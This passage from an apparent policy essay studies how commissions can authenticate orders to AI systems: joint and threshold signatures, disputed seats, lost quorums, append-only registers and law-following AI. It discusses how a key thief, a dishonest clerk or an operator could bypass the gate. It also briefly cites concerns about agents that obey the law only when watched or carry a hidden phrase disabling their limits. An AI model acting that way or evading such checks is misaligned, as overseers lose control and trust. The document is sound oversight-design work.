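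The Court's reasoning also means that members must be able to withdraw a vote until the order is issued. A dishonest clerk could leave a withdrawal out of the file, so each member needs a way to send the withdrawal directly to the gate.

Returning a file that contains a dead member's ballot may also be safer than skipping that ballot and counting the rest. All ten living judges in *Yovino* agreed on the outcome and disagreed only about the reasons, so a gate that counted votes on the outcome would have found a clear majority without Reinhardt. The Supreme Court still vacated the whole judgment and sent the case back.

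### A commissioner whose seat was in dispute

Nobody in *Yovino* disputed when the judge had left office, but the courts disagreed for almost a year about whether Slaughter had left hers.

On 18 March 2025 the White House told Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the FTC's two remaining Democrats, by email that President Trump had removed them with immediate effect. The statute let a president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the White House alleged none of these in the email. The Supreme Court had upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case about another FTC commissioner. The White House argued that the precedent did not fit the modern FTC.

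Under the precedent then in force, Slaughter's key should have kept working, but it would almost certainly have stopped if the agency maintained the roster. Soon after the email, the FTC cut off both commissioners' access to their email and files and listed them on its website as former commissioners. The two said that only the chair and the executive director could have ordered this, and the government did not dispute it. The chair would therefore, in effect, have decided whether two other commissioners could vote.

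The disputed removal had stopped Bedoya's pay, and the rules restricted what other work he could take. He resigned in June because he could no longer afford to go without pay. His signed resignation would have ended any doubt about his key, even though the disputed removal had led to it.

On 17 July the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2025) declared Slaughter's removal "without legal effect" and said she was still a rightful member. The judge also barred FTC officials from interfering with her duties, as EPIC's *FTC Commissioner Slaughter Reinstated by Court* (2025) reports. By the next morning the agency's website listed her again, according to the Associated Press' *Judge restores Democrat to Federal Trade Commission* (2025). Her key should have worked again, but the officials who had shut her out would have had to reactivate it.

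It should then have stopped after four days. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Appendix* (2025) reproduces an appeals court order of 21 July that paused the ruling while the judges considered a longer pause. On 2 September the appeals court ended the pause and refused the longer one. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Commissioner Can Stay in Office for Now, Court Says* (2025) reports that the judges held, by two votes to one, that the 1935 precedent bound them.

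Chief Justice John Roberts paused her reinstatement again later that month, according to the ABA Journal. On 22 September, the U.S. Supreme Court kept the July ruling on hold while it considered the case (*Trump v. Slaughter*, 2025). The vote was six to three, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*.

The U.S. Supreme Court issued its final decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Six justices held that the limit on removing FTC commissioners violates the separation of powers, because the agency exercises executive power and the president must be able to control those who do. They overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Three justices dissented.

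| From | Should her key have worked? | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 18 March 2025 | Yes, under the precedent then in force | The president, with FTC officials cutting off her access |
| 17 July 2025 | Yes | One trial judge |
| 21 July 2025 | No, for the time being | The appeals court |
| 2 September 2025 | Yes | Two of three appeals judges |
| Later in September 2025 | No, for the time being | The chief justice, then six justices |
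| 29 June 2026 | No | Six justices |

In hindsight the removal was lawful, and on that view her key should have been disabled from the first day. But no gate could have applied that answer in July 2025, when the only court to have ruled had found the removal unlawful.

### What the gate should do with a disputed seat

If Slaughter's key had been suspended at the agency's first email and then updated to follow each ruling, it would have changed state five times in about six months. With separate signatures, each change requires one signed update marking the key as suspended or active, while a threshold signature requires another round of resharing. Slaughter could also have kept an old share from every period in which she was active under the threshold scheme.

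The gate could accept such updates directly from the courts, so that a reinstatement would not depend on the officials who had opposed it. Each update has to name the ruling it changes, and the gate needs a record of which court outranks which, because the newest court document does not always control. On 24 July 2025, the trial judge refused to suspend her own ruling while the appeals court's pause from three days earlier was still in force. A gate that followed the most recent document would have wrongly switched the key back on.

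It is also uncertain whether courts have this power. *Supreme Court lets Trump fire FTC Democrat despite 90-year-old precedent*, a news report on the September order, says the justices also asked the parties to argue whether a federal court may prevent a person's removal from public office at all. If the answer is no, a gate that restored keys on a judge's signature would give judges a power they lack in law.

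A disputed seat can affect orders that the disputed member never signs. In late July 2025 the FTC had three undisputed members. Its quorum is a majority of the available members, so it was two without Slaughter and three with her. An order in which only two commissioners took part was therefore valid only if she had lost her seat.

The gate could run the participation test twice, once with the disputed member and once without, and immediately accept only orders that pass both times. An FTC order passed by two votes to one among the three undisputed members would have qualified. But merely disputing a seat could then delay a valid order. If A, B and E outvote C and D, and E receives a baseless removal notice, the order passes 3–2 with E but fails 2–2 without E. The gate should therefore require both tests only when the notice comes from someone with at least an arguable power to remove the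 member, and a court should be able to lift that requirement quickly.

Different bodies need different rules for revoking a dismissed member's key. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court upheld similar protection from removal for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Trump had tried to dismiss one governor, Lisa Cook, in August 2025 over alleged mortgage fraud, which she denies. She keeps her seat while her case continues, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) explains. A dismissal notice from the president should therefore switch off an FTC commissioner's key at once but leave a Federal Reserve governor's key working until the courts have ruled.

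The ruling also weakens the independence that several keys are supposed to provide at bodies like the FTC. The president can now remove any commissioner who will not sign, but cannot sign in that commissioner's place or fill the vacancy without the Senate's consent. Because the FTC's quorum shrinks with its membership, two cooperative commissioners could then act for the whole agency. The Congressional Research Service suggests Congress could require a fixed number of members to be present. Removing the dissenters would then stop the agency from acting until the Senate confirmed replacements.

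## Lost keys, lost quorums and urgent orders

A commission that cannot act is safe from forged orders but cannot issue genuine ones. Nearly every precaution against an unauthorized freeze of Alder Bank also makes it a little harder for authorized people to freeze it.

### An election that nobody could count

In late 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held an online election for seven posts, according to heise online's *WTF*. The voting system, Helios, encrypted the ballots, and decrypting the result required all three trustees, who each held part of the key. IACR (2025) explained that this requirement stopped any two trustees from colluding to decide the outcome or read individual votes.

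One trustee permanently lost his key, so nobody could decrypt the election result. The association voided the election and ran it again from 21 November to 20 December. He resigned as trustee, and the association promised written instructions for trustees and a 2-of-3 rule.

The new rule allows two trustees to collude, which the old rule was meant to prevent, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, a post on a security expert's blog. Another reader proposed a 3-of-5 rule, which would still prevent two trustees from colluding and would let the group survive two lost keys.

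The trustees' lesson applies to a commission too, although they were decrypting and a commission signs. Threshold schemes split a private key in the same way for both purposes, and a group with fewer than t working shares can do neither. But the consequences differ. Only the lost key could open the encrypted ballots, so losing it destroyed the result. A commission that loses its signing key can make another, and its old orders will still verify under the old public key, but it loses time while every gate installs the new key. The cryptographers could wait a month, but a commission may have to stop a bank's payments by midnight.

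Separate signatures are more forgiving. A lost key costs the commission one member's signature until that member enrols a new device.

### Availability and compromise in numbers

Suppose each key is unavailable 10% of the time, because its holder is ill or travelling or the device is broken, and that each key has a 2% chance of being in a thief's hands. If all of this happens independently, the usual rules compare as follows:

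| Rule | Enough keys available | Enough keys compromised | Odds of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 72.9% | 0.0008% | 1 in 125,000 |
| 2-of-3 | 97.2% | 0.12% | 1 in 840 |
| 3-of-5 | 99.1% | 0.008% | 1 in 13,000 |
| 5-of-9 | 99.9% | 0.00004% | 1 in 2.7 million |

If each key is independently available with probability 0.9, the chance that all three keys in a 2-of-3 scheme are available is 0.9³ = 0.729, and the chance that exactly two are is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243. The chance that at least two are available, enough to sign an order, is therefore 0.972.

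Moving from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 reduces how often the group cannot sign from 27.1% to 2.8% of the time, but makes a successful theft about 150 times as likely. A 3-of-5 rule is both more available and harder to steal from than 2-of-3. That improvement comes from having more people, though, and a court with three judges cannot appoint two more to improve its key management. Requiring every member to sign becomes less reliable as a body grows, and a 9-of-9 rule would work only 39% of the time.

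The 10% and 2% are only illustrations, and the result depends mostly on the assumption that devices become unavailable or get stolen independently. Suppose three of the five commissioners keep their devices in one office safe, which is inaccessible 10% of the time and which a thief has a 2% chance of opening. Whatever happens to the other two devices, the commission can then meet the 3-of-5 threshold 90% of the time and a thief has a 2% chance of meeting it, the same as with a single key.

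Shared software has a similar effect. If there is a 0.1% chance that a flaw in the signing program exposes every key at once, the total risk of theft is about 0.22% for 2-of-3, 0.11% for 3-of-5 and 0.10% for 5-of-9. Going from 3-of-5 to 5-of-9 then reduces the risk by about 7%, whereas with independent keys it made a theft about 200 times less likely. A faulty update could also disable all nine devices at once.

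### A working key without a working commission

If commissioner C loses her signing device, the commission can still lawfully act but lacks C's signature as proof that she took part. If instead the terms of C, D and E all expire, A's and B's devices still work, but A and B have no quorum. The gate receives two members' signatures in both cases. A technician who lowers the threshold might help a lawful majority in the first case, but in the second would let two people use powers they do not have.

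The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which decides disputes between American federal employees and their agencies, went more than five years without a quorum. The three-seat board lost its quorum when a member left in January 2017, and MSPB's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Lack of Board Quorum* (2019) records that by March 2019 it had no members. MSPB's *HQ Case Processing Data* shows that the quorum was restored on 4 March 2022, when 3,793 cases were waiting.

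A federal appeals court required dismissed employees to finish their cases at the board before going to court, and called the missing quorum a "temporary circumstance", as Bednar and Phillips recount.

By the end of September 2022, 87% of the old cases were still waiting. A year later, half were, and by fiscal 2024 the share had fallen to 6%, according to MeriTalk. Government Executive (2024) credits electronic voting, a triage system, short orders with little explanation, and more settlements. Staff had previously carried vote sheets and case files between offices. Better technology helped the members clear the backlog, but the board could not have used it to decide any cases during the five years without a quorum. In March 2025 the board lost its quorum again, just as the government was dismissing thousands of employees.

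The National Labor Relations Board, which has five seats and a quorum of three, had a shorter interruption. President Trump removed one member in January 2025, and litigation over the removal caused the board to lose and regain its quorum. Another member's term later expired, leaving only one member. Honigman's *The National Labor Relations Board Regains a Quorum and Resumes Operations*, a law firm's summary, explains that without a quorum the board could not decide unfair labor practice cases or objections to union elections. An acting general counsel continued day-to-day enforcement.

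Sources differ on when the NLRB regained its quorum. Honigman gives 18 December 2025, when the Senate confirmed two new members. Mier (2026), in *The NLRB in April 2026*, gives 7 January 2026, when they were sworn in. A roster of signers should add members only once they are sworn in, as it would for a new FTC commissioner.

The board had only the three members it needed for its restored quorum, and the term of one, David Prouty, ended in August 2026. Wiessner (2026) reports in *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican control* that on 7 August the Senate confirmed Prouty for a second term and James Macy for an empty seat. If the Senate had confirmed neither, the board would soon have had only two members again.

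### Leaving the powers to a smaller group

The labor board had tried to prepare for a lost quorum once before. In December 2007 it had four members and expected to lose two within days. Its statute let it delegate its powers to a group of three or more members, with two members as the group's quorum. The board delegated all its powers to members Liebman, Schaumber and Kirsanow. Kirsanow's appointment expired three days after the delegation took effect. Liebman and Schaumber decided almost 600 cases on their own over the next 27 months.

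New Process Steel, which had lost a case before the two remaining members of the National Labor Relations Board, challenged their authority and won 5–4 in the U.S. Supreme Court's *New Process Steel, L. P. v. NLRB* (2010). The majority held that a group using the board's delegated powers had to keep three members throughout. Otherwise, a third member could have served for one minute and left the other two to run the board indefinitely, despite its quorum of three.

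Some lower courts had compared such a group to an appeals panel, in which two judges can finish a case after the third dies. The Supreme Court thought the two situations very different, because a panel has particular cases to finish, while the group had power over every case that might arise long after its third member had left. When a group had all three members, the statute still allowed two of them to decide a case from which the third was disqualified.

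In 2007 the labor board had also given its general counsel continuing authority over litigation. Bednar and Phillips read a footnote in the ruling as suggesting that earlier delegations to people outside the group can survive a lost quorum. Mier notes that the board took the same view of its regional directors in its first published decision after the 2025 gap, holding that they may keep using their delegated authority if it loses its quorum again.

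### A standing delegation to an AI system

The example commission might want a similar arrangement for its AI system. While all five members are in office, they could sign an order letting the system freeze a bank for 24 hours when no quorum exists. *New Process Steel* is only a guide here, because the Court was interpreting one American statute and had no reason to consider software.

Suppose the delegation requires the AI to obey any two of A, B and C. Once C leaves office, A and B are in much the same position as Liebman and Schaumber. Under a statute like the labor board's, their orders would be void, even though the delegation still has five valid signatures.

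Now suppose the delegation sets a fixed rule that the AI must freeze any bank whose reserves fall below a stated amount. This is closer to a delegation to staff. The commission could also argue that it has delegated nothing, because it has already made the decision and the AI only detects when the condition is met. That argument is fairly strong for a numerical limit but weak if the text covers "any bank that appears unsafe", because the AI then makes the judgment that the law gave to the commissioners.

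An AI could also multiply the damage from a legal mistake. Liebman and Schaumber decided about five cases a week. A system that handles thousands of transactions a minute could take 600 doubtful actions in a morning, and each could need undoing if a court later rejected the delegation. A limit on the number of actions would help, and the gate can easily enforce one.

If revoking an order takes a quorum, the commission cannot revoke the delegation while it is in use, because the delegation operates only when there is no quorum. The labor board's version sensibly ended automatically when membership returned to three, but that could have taken years. An AI delegation should also have an expiry date and name somebody outside the commission who can suspend it. The gate has to check the roster before every action, since the signatures will look the same after all five signers have retired.

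### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | For a lost key | For a lost quorum | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare devices | Works well | No help | A second device to steal |
| Recovery by another institution | Works, if it can enrol a new key | Needs a law that lets it fill seats or take over | It could enrol an impostor |
| Interim order by one judge | Works for a short time | Works if the judge belongs to another body | One stolen key may be enough |
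| Delegation made in advance | Works | May work, depending on the statute | Nobody may be able to withdraw it |
| Order that lapses unless renewed | Limits how long an old order runs | Limits how long an old order runs | A useful order ends by accident |

Spare devices are cheap, and a single backup would have saved the cryptographers' election. Suppose the 10% unavailability comes entirely from lost or broken devices, and each trustee keeps a second device somewhere else. Both devices fail only 1% of the time, so trustees under a 3-of-3 rule can act 97% of the time, about as often as under 2-of-3 without spares. The extra devices raise the risk of compromise to about 0.006%, still roughly a twentieth of the risk under 2-of-3. A spare doesn't help when the trustee is in hospital. The gate must also count members, not devices, or A could vote twice.

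If members sign separately, the registrar replaces a sitting member's lost key by enrolling a new one. A threshold group can rebuild a lost share if at least t other shares survive. In the three-judge example, Judges 1 and 2 hold 10 and 2, so Judge 3's share must be 2×2 − 10 = −6, which is 5 modulo 11. Real devices would disguise their numbers so that only Judge 3 learned the result. Under a 3-of-3 rule, a lost share cannot be rebuilt because the other two do not determine it. Another institution could keep a complete copy of the group key as insurance, but it could then sign as the commission whenever it liked.

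Recovering a quorum takes legislation. When the Export-Import Bank of the United States has no quorum, its statute provides for a temporary board made up mostly of people who already hold other government posts, which are rarely empty for long. Bednar and Phillips found only two other commissions for which Congress itself had written rules on acting without a quorum. The chair and one other member of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can exercise its powers for up to a year. Two members can take some actions at the Federal Reserve if they agree.

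Most fallback arrangements come from the commissions themselves. When the FTC has no quorum, a remaining commissioner exercises certain delegated functions. If there are no commissioners, the general counsel does so after consulting other officials. The merit board's rule only lets a remaining member help the parties towards a settlement. Eleven of the 76 commissions have emergency rules. The bylaws of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting allow a majority of the "surviving members" to act after a catastrophe. But 32 commissions have no fallback of any kind, and an engineer should not invent one for them.

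The 10% figure is too optimistic for an urgent order, because a commissioner who can sign within a day may be asleep at three in the morning. If each of the five commissioners independently has a 50% chance of responding within ten minutes, there is a 50% chance that at least three will respond in time and a 97% chance that at least one will.

This is a good argument for interim orders signed by one judge. Courts already use them. Chief Justice Roberts, for example, paused Rebecca Slaughter's reinstatement at the FTC before the full Supreme Court voted on it. The drawback is that a thief needs only one key. If any of five judges can issue the order, and each key has an independent 2% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 9.6%. A duty rota reduces this to 2%, because the gate accepts only the key of the judge on duty. That judge can also be expected to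 stay awake for urgent requests.

Interim orders should therefore do little and expire soon. The gate could accept one per case, for at most 12 hours, and immediately notify every commissioner. It should reject a second interim order on the same facts, since a judge who could renew the freeze every 12 hours would have replaced the commission. If there is no quorum to confirm the order, this limit will sometimes let a dangerous bank reopen, and only the legislature can properly fix that.

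An expiry date determines what happens when nobody can reach a decision, but it does not help anyone reach one. During the merit board's five-year gap, an AI system running under a permanent order could have continued with nobody able to correct it, while one that needed a monthly renewal would have stopped within weeks. Stopping is the better default for an untested system that denies people benefits. If a system pays those benefits, a missed renewal could do more harm than an outdated instruction. The same could be true of the expiring rules in AI chips.

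### Fewer members to stop than to start

Designers often want a system that is hard to start and easy to stop. On a five-member commission with the same 10% and 2% figures, the choice looks like this:

| Members needed to stop the AI | Enough keys available | Enough keys compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 0.38% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.008% |

The case for requiring few signatures to halt an AI system is strongest when the action is hard to reverse and waiting does little harm. If a system is about to liquidate a bank's assets on a forged order, one commissioner who notices should be able to stop it without two colleagues' signatures. Mistakenly halting a lawful sale would delay it by a few hours, which is far less harmful than missing a forged order that could destroy the bank. A low number also lets the last two members of a depleted commission halt a system that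 they no longer have the authority to instruct.

However, a lower threshold for stopping an order lets a minority defeat a lawful decision. If three commissioners vote to freeze Alder Bank and two vote against, a two-member stopping rule lets the two dissenters cancel the freeze a minute later. The rule also delegates the commission's power to a smaller group, so it needs a legal basis. The labor board's statute would be hard to rely on for this, because it permits delegation only to groups of at least three.

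Stopping an AI is sometimes more dangerous than letting it run. Suppose an AI is holding Alder Bank's payments while the bank's owners try to withdraw everything. Stopping the AI would release the money, perhaps beyond recovery. If any one of the five commissioners can stop it, the owners need to bribe or hack only one of them, even though starting the freeze took a quorum and a majority. The same problem arises with an AI that balances a power grid or screens payments for fraud.

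The commission should judge each instruction by what it would change and how easily somebody could reverse it, rather than by whether it is called a "start" or a "stop". The same instruction can be described either way, since ending a freeze on payments also starts the payments. A wrongful freeze and a wrongful release can both be ruinous, so instructions to freeze and to release should both have to pass the full participation test.

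A pause can have a lower threshold if it prevents new actions and leaves existing ones in place. For two hours, one commissioner could stop the AI from freezing any more banks, while Alder Bank's payments stayed on hold. The pause would carry that commissioner's signature, so colleagues would know whom to question, and the gate would not let the same person repeat it without a vote. The pause could still do harm if a second bank began to fail during those two hours, so the other commissioners need a quick way to lift it by an ordinary majority. Ordinary software must keep the existing holds in place while the AI is paused. If the holds depend on the AI running, the gate should require the full vote for a pause, because pausing the AI would release the money.

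## Comparing joint signatures with an official seal and a public register

Most institutions already have a simpler way to prove that an order is genuine. The commission votes by its usual procedure, and its secretary, who kept the minutes, applies the official seal. A digital seal is an ordinary signature made with one institutional key. The secretary then enters the order in a public register, where the bank, the press and the commissioners can look it up.

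### The case for one seal

A secretary can apply rules that software handles badly. She can judge whether D received proper notice, whether C was disqualified or just on holiday, and what a cabinet concluded without voting. The gate needs only one public key and no decision rule. Nobody has to replace a key when a member leaves, and a member who has lost her signing device can still vote by raising her hand. A court that keeps its votes secret can continue to. American appeals courts already work similarly, with the clerk signing the judgment.

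Whoever controls the seal can issue orders in the commission's name. The public register is supposed to make up for this weakness, because five commissioners who never voted for an order can see it there and object.

### How an append-only log works

An ordinary database would be a poor register because its administrator could add a false order to stop payments, wait for it to take effect and then delete the entry. An append-only log makes deletions detectable. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify such a log in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* for the certificates that authenticate websites, and note that the same mechanism could record any kind of data.

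The log hashes every entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, the root. Suppose the register holds seven orders and the Alder Bank freeze is the fourth. The gate can confirm this with three extra hashes from the register:

1. It hashes the freeze order and combines the result with the hash of the third order.
2. It combines that result with the hash that covers the first two orders.
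3. It combines that result with the hash that covers the last three.

The final result must equal the register's signed root. For a register of a million orders, the proof needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

Anyone who saved an earlier root can also check that nobody has altered or deleted the orders it covered. If the register held four orders yesterday and holds seven today, yesterday's root combined with the hash of the three new orders must give today's root. If somebody had changed or removed one of the first four, the result would not match.

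The gate also has to refuse any order that comes without proof that it is in the register. A thief who steals the seal then has to publish a forged order to use it. Web browsers already apply this rule to certificates. MDN's *Certificate Transparency*, a reference page for web developers, lists Chrome and Firefox among the browsers that require logging. Apple uses the same idea for AI. In a passage Willison (2024) quotes, it promises that its devices will send data only to AI servers that can prove they run publicly listed software.

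### Finding out too late

A log lets the people affected by a false certificate detect it afterwards, if somebody checks the log. As Laurie and colleagues acknowledge, it does not stop anyone from issuing one.

Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how long that can take. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate issuer called Fina issued twelve certificates for an internet address used by Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare didn't notice them until outsiders raised the matter in September 2025, even though it runs such logs itself and alerts its customers to suspicious entries. Its alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses, and it had too many certificates for staff to review by hand. Fina said the certificates were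 for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse.

A commission that issues only a few orders a month can check the register much more easily, because the register can message all five commissioners about each entry. But the AI system can stop Alder Bank's payments within seconds, so even a message sent immediately may arrive after the damage has begun. If the gate waited an hour after publication, the commissioners would have time to object, but the bank's owners could use that hour to empty the bank.

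A register can keep an order secret at first by publishing only a hash and sending the full text privately to the commissioners. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar system for American surveillance orders, which courts often keep secret. The judge posts a commitment, a string that hides the order but fixes its contents, along with the date when the secrecy ends. Investigators who request data from a company must then post a proof that their request matches an order to which a judge has committed, without revealing the request or the order.

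Frankle and colleagues mention a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under their system, the prosecutor could not have produced the proof, because no judge had posted a matching order. The system does not detect collusion between investigators and a company if neither posts anything. The researchers rely on the judge who later sees the data as evidence to catch this, but the data may never reach a court.

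Even if a register entry hides an order's contents, it shows when the order was posted. If a banking regulator posts a hash on a Friday evening, rumours may start about the country's weak banks. The regulator would avoid this by posting a hash every ten minutes, whether or not there is a new order.

A dishonest register operator could also show the gate a history that includes the forged freeze while showing everyone else one without it. Laurie and colleagues accept this risk and treat each log as a trusted party. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposes that independent witnesses sign every statement before anyone relies on it. The witnesses confirm only that they have seen the statement, without having to judge whether it is true, and ideally publish their own copies.

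Their prototype collected signatures from more than 8,000 witnesses in under two seconds. The commission could manage with seven, such as the audit office, a court registry and a few universities. If the gate required four of them to sign, an attacker would need four dishonest witnesses to keep an entry hidden, because any honest witness who signed it would publish it.

### Combining signatures, seal and log

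The commission can use the three methods together:

1. The members sign their participation statements and ballots, all containing the hash of the order.
2. The secretary checks the file against the minutes and adds the seal, which also certifies that every member received notice.
3. The register enters the order, or its hash if the order is still secret, and the witnesses sign the new root.
4. The gate runs the participation test, checks the seal and the proof of entry, and only then lets the AI system act.
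5. Every commissioner receives a copy of what the gate accepted.

The drawback is that each part can block a lawful order. If the members' devices, the secretary and the register are each available 99% of the time, independently of one another, all three are available only 97% of the time. A deputy secretary and a second register would recover most of the difference. A deputy would also help if the secretary refused to seal a decision she disliked.

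### Five ways to issue a false order

The table compares the designs in five cases. "Prevented" means the gate refuses the order. "Exposed" means the AI system acts, but people outside the plot can discover the order or see that it is missing from the register. "Missed" means the AI system acts and the design gives outsiders no warning.

| Case | Members' signatures | Seal and register | All three |
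|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest clerk with access to the seal | Prevented | Exposed | Prevented |
| Chair acting alone | Prevented | Prevented if the secretary refuses, otherwise exposed | Prevented |
| Coerced majority | Missed | Order exposed, coercion missed | Order exposed, coercion missed |
| Head of government who replaces members | Missed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Operator who controls the gate | Missed | Exposed if somebody checks the register | Exposed if somebody checks the register |

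Joint signatures protect better than the seal and register only against misuse by the clerk or the chair. They do better there because the gate rejects the order before any payment stops.

How well the seal restrains the chair depends on who can dismiss the secretary. If the chair can, the chair controls the seal in practice. A simple improvement is to require a second signature from an ordinary member, chosen by rota. This would take two keys instead of five or six, and would stop the secretary and the chair from issuing an order on their own. It would not prove that a majority had voted for the order, but it would probably be enough for many bodies.

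Coercion is harder to deal with, because threatened members still produce valid ballots and the secretary sees an ordinary vote. The register can at least stop the coercer from using the order in secret. *Tor with collective signatures* describes the danger of secret use for Tor, an anonymity network whose users rely on a signed directory of its computers. Anyone who obtained five of the nine signing keys by theft or coercion could make a false directory and use it only against victims in one part of the world. The proposal therefore adds witnesses, so that nobody can use a directory without showing it to them. But even when published, a coerced order to freeze Alder Bank would look much like a genuine one.

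A head of government who lawfully replaces three commissioners does not need a false order, since the new members' votes are the commission's votes. If the replacement was unlawful, whether the gate accepts the new members' signatures depends on who controls the roster. Publishing the signatures would show that the deciding votes came from people appointed last week, which a seal alone would not show. Publication adds little when the changes in membership are already widely known, as they were when President Trump removed two FTC commissioners.

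An operator who controls the gate can skip every check. If Alder Bank's payments stopped, the bank would notice, search the register and find no order, which would be good evidence for a court, but somebody under secret surveillance would not know to search.

### Genuine orders that are illegal

All three designs test whether an order is authentic, meaning that it came from the commission, but not whether it is lawful. The five commissioners could unanimously freeze a healthy bank because it lends to an opposition newspaper. The signatures, the seal and the log entry would all be valid, and the gate would accept the order.

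Conversely, the gate will refuse a lawful decision if a member's broken device leaves the file a signature short.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose designing AI agents in government to refuse illegal orders. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would harm their boss. Like Forethought, they worry about losing officials who might refuse such orders, and they add a legal reason why punishment afterwards is a weak substitute.

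O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under federal civil rights law, but an AI warden is not a "person" under that law. If the state has immunity, the prisoner may have nobody to sue. They therefore favour testing AI agents for obedience to the law before a government can use them in its most dangerous roles.

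O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, suggest that Congress could make such testing a condition of funding. They acknowledge that the testing is difficult because an agent might follow the law only while somebody is watching, or a hidden phrase might switch off its legal limits.

Putting a law-following agent behind the gate would give the commission a second check, but it would also let a machine refuse a unanimous commission. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss how such an agent should decide what is legal. If it relies on its own reading of the law, it may reach eccentric conclusions. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but many rules that bind officials never come before a court. O'Keefe and colleagues are open to letting an agent take some legal risk. That seems right for a bank freeze, where a mistaken refusal could let the owners take the money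 overnight, while a court could lift a doubtful freeze the next day, so the agent should refuse only clear violations.

They also worry that if one trial judge could change how every law-following agent interprets the law, that judge would have extraordinary power, and an eccentric ruling would take effect everywhere at once. They suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. Joint signatures would suit that panel well, because a forged ruling could redirect a whole government's AI systems.

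### Approving the system before it receives orders

An order can also be authentic, lawful and still abusive. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) imagines an AI system that combines data the government already holds lawfully, finds thousands of undetected crimes and recommends prosecutions. A malicious government could use it to pursue its opponents and ignore its friends. Selective prosecution is hard to prove in court. O'Keefe argues that law-following AI would not reliably prevent such abuses, because loopholes are legal by definition and clever AI systems will be good at finding them.

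His remedy resembles the Senate's confirmation of senior officials. Congress would ban AI by default in "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home. To use a system there, the president would have to send Congress a detailed proposal with test results, safeguards, a list of permitted users and the changes that engineers could later make. Congress would negotiate and then pass an ordinary law approving that particular system. Narrow AI systems and testing would be exempt. Officials who deliberately broke the ban, and vendors who helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

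O'Keefe concedes much of the objection that Congress is gridlocked and knows little about AI, but he thinks that automating the executive branch without closer oversight would be disastrous. He proposes a research office for Congress with separate majority and minority staff, so that both parties have experts they trust.

The proposal would usefully complement signatures because it addresses whether the government should have the system at all. It would not authenticate the orders the system later receives, and a president whose party controls Congress could probably get a bad system approved. But Congress could require joint signatures as a condition of approval. O'Keefe suggests that for especially risky systems, breaking any condition could cancel the whole approval. An operator who bypassed the signature requirement would then be running a banned system.

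### What joint signing costs

Members' time is the easiest burden to estimate. If each of the five commissioners spends ten minutes per order checking the device's display, comparing the hash and signing, 20 orders a year take about 17 hours in total. At 2,000 orders, the total is about 1,670 hours, roughly a full year's work for one commissioner.

Devices need support whenever an emergency happens. With a spare for each member, the commission has ten devices to update, test and replace. New members need training, and everyone needs occasional practice, since a commissioner who last signed an order in March may not remember in November what to do when two hashes differ. The seal avoids most of this work because a secretary uses it every week.

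Litigation could cost more than the equipment, because each formal step a commission adopts gives its opponents another ground for a challenge. A bank that wants to escape a freeze will look for any defect in the file, such as a wrong version number or a missing participation statement. Courts can take such defects seriously, as the German patent court did when a decision carried two signatures instead of three.

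The legislature can limit this by requiring the signatures for the machine to act, but not for the decision to be valid. If a member's device fails, the commission's vote still binds Alder Bank, and officials can enforce it by telephone and paper while she gets a new one. The law should also let a bank challenge an order whose signatures are all valid, because otherwise someone with a stolen key could create an order that no court could examine.

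### Which orders deserve joint signatures

The extra benefit of joint signing over a seal and register is mostly that it prevents the harm a false order would do before somebody noticed and reversed it. Suppose a commissioner's time costs $120 an hour, so the 50 minutes of signing cost $100 per order. If, for every 10,000 orders, joint signing stops one false order that the register would only have exposed, it is worth the members' time when that order would have done more than $1 million of damage before its reversal. These figures are guesses, but a wrongful bank freeze could easily do that much damage, while a mistaken request for paperwork would not.

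| Order | Harm if false | Frequency | Reversible? | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request a bank's quarterly figures | Small | Daily | Yes | Seal and register |
| Hold a suspicious card payment | Usually small | Thousands a day | Usually | A jointly signed rule that software applies |
| Freeze a bank | Possibly ruinous | A few a year | Only partly | Signatures, seal and log |
| Sell a failed bank's assets | Ruinous | Rare | No | Signatures, seal and log |
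| Secretly monitor an account | Serious | Weekly | No, once somebody has read the data | Signatures and a hashed log entry |

Frequent orders are a reason to require joint signatures on the rule behind them instead of on each order. Commissioners cannot seriously consider thousands of card payments a day, and asking them to sign each one would train them to sign without reading. They can consider the rule for holding payments, sign it together and review it every few months. A false rule could also do far more damage than a false hold on one payment.

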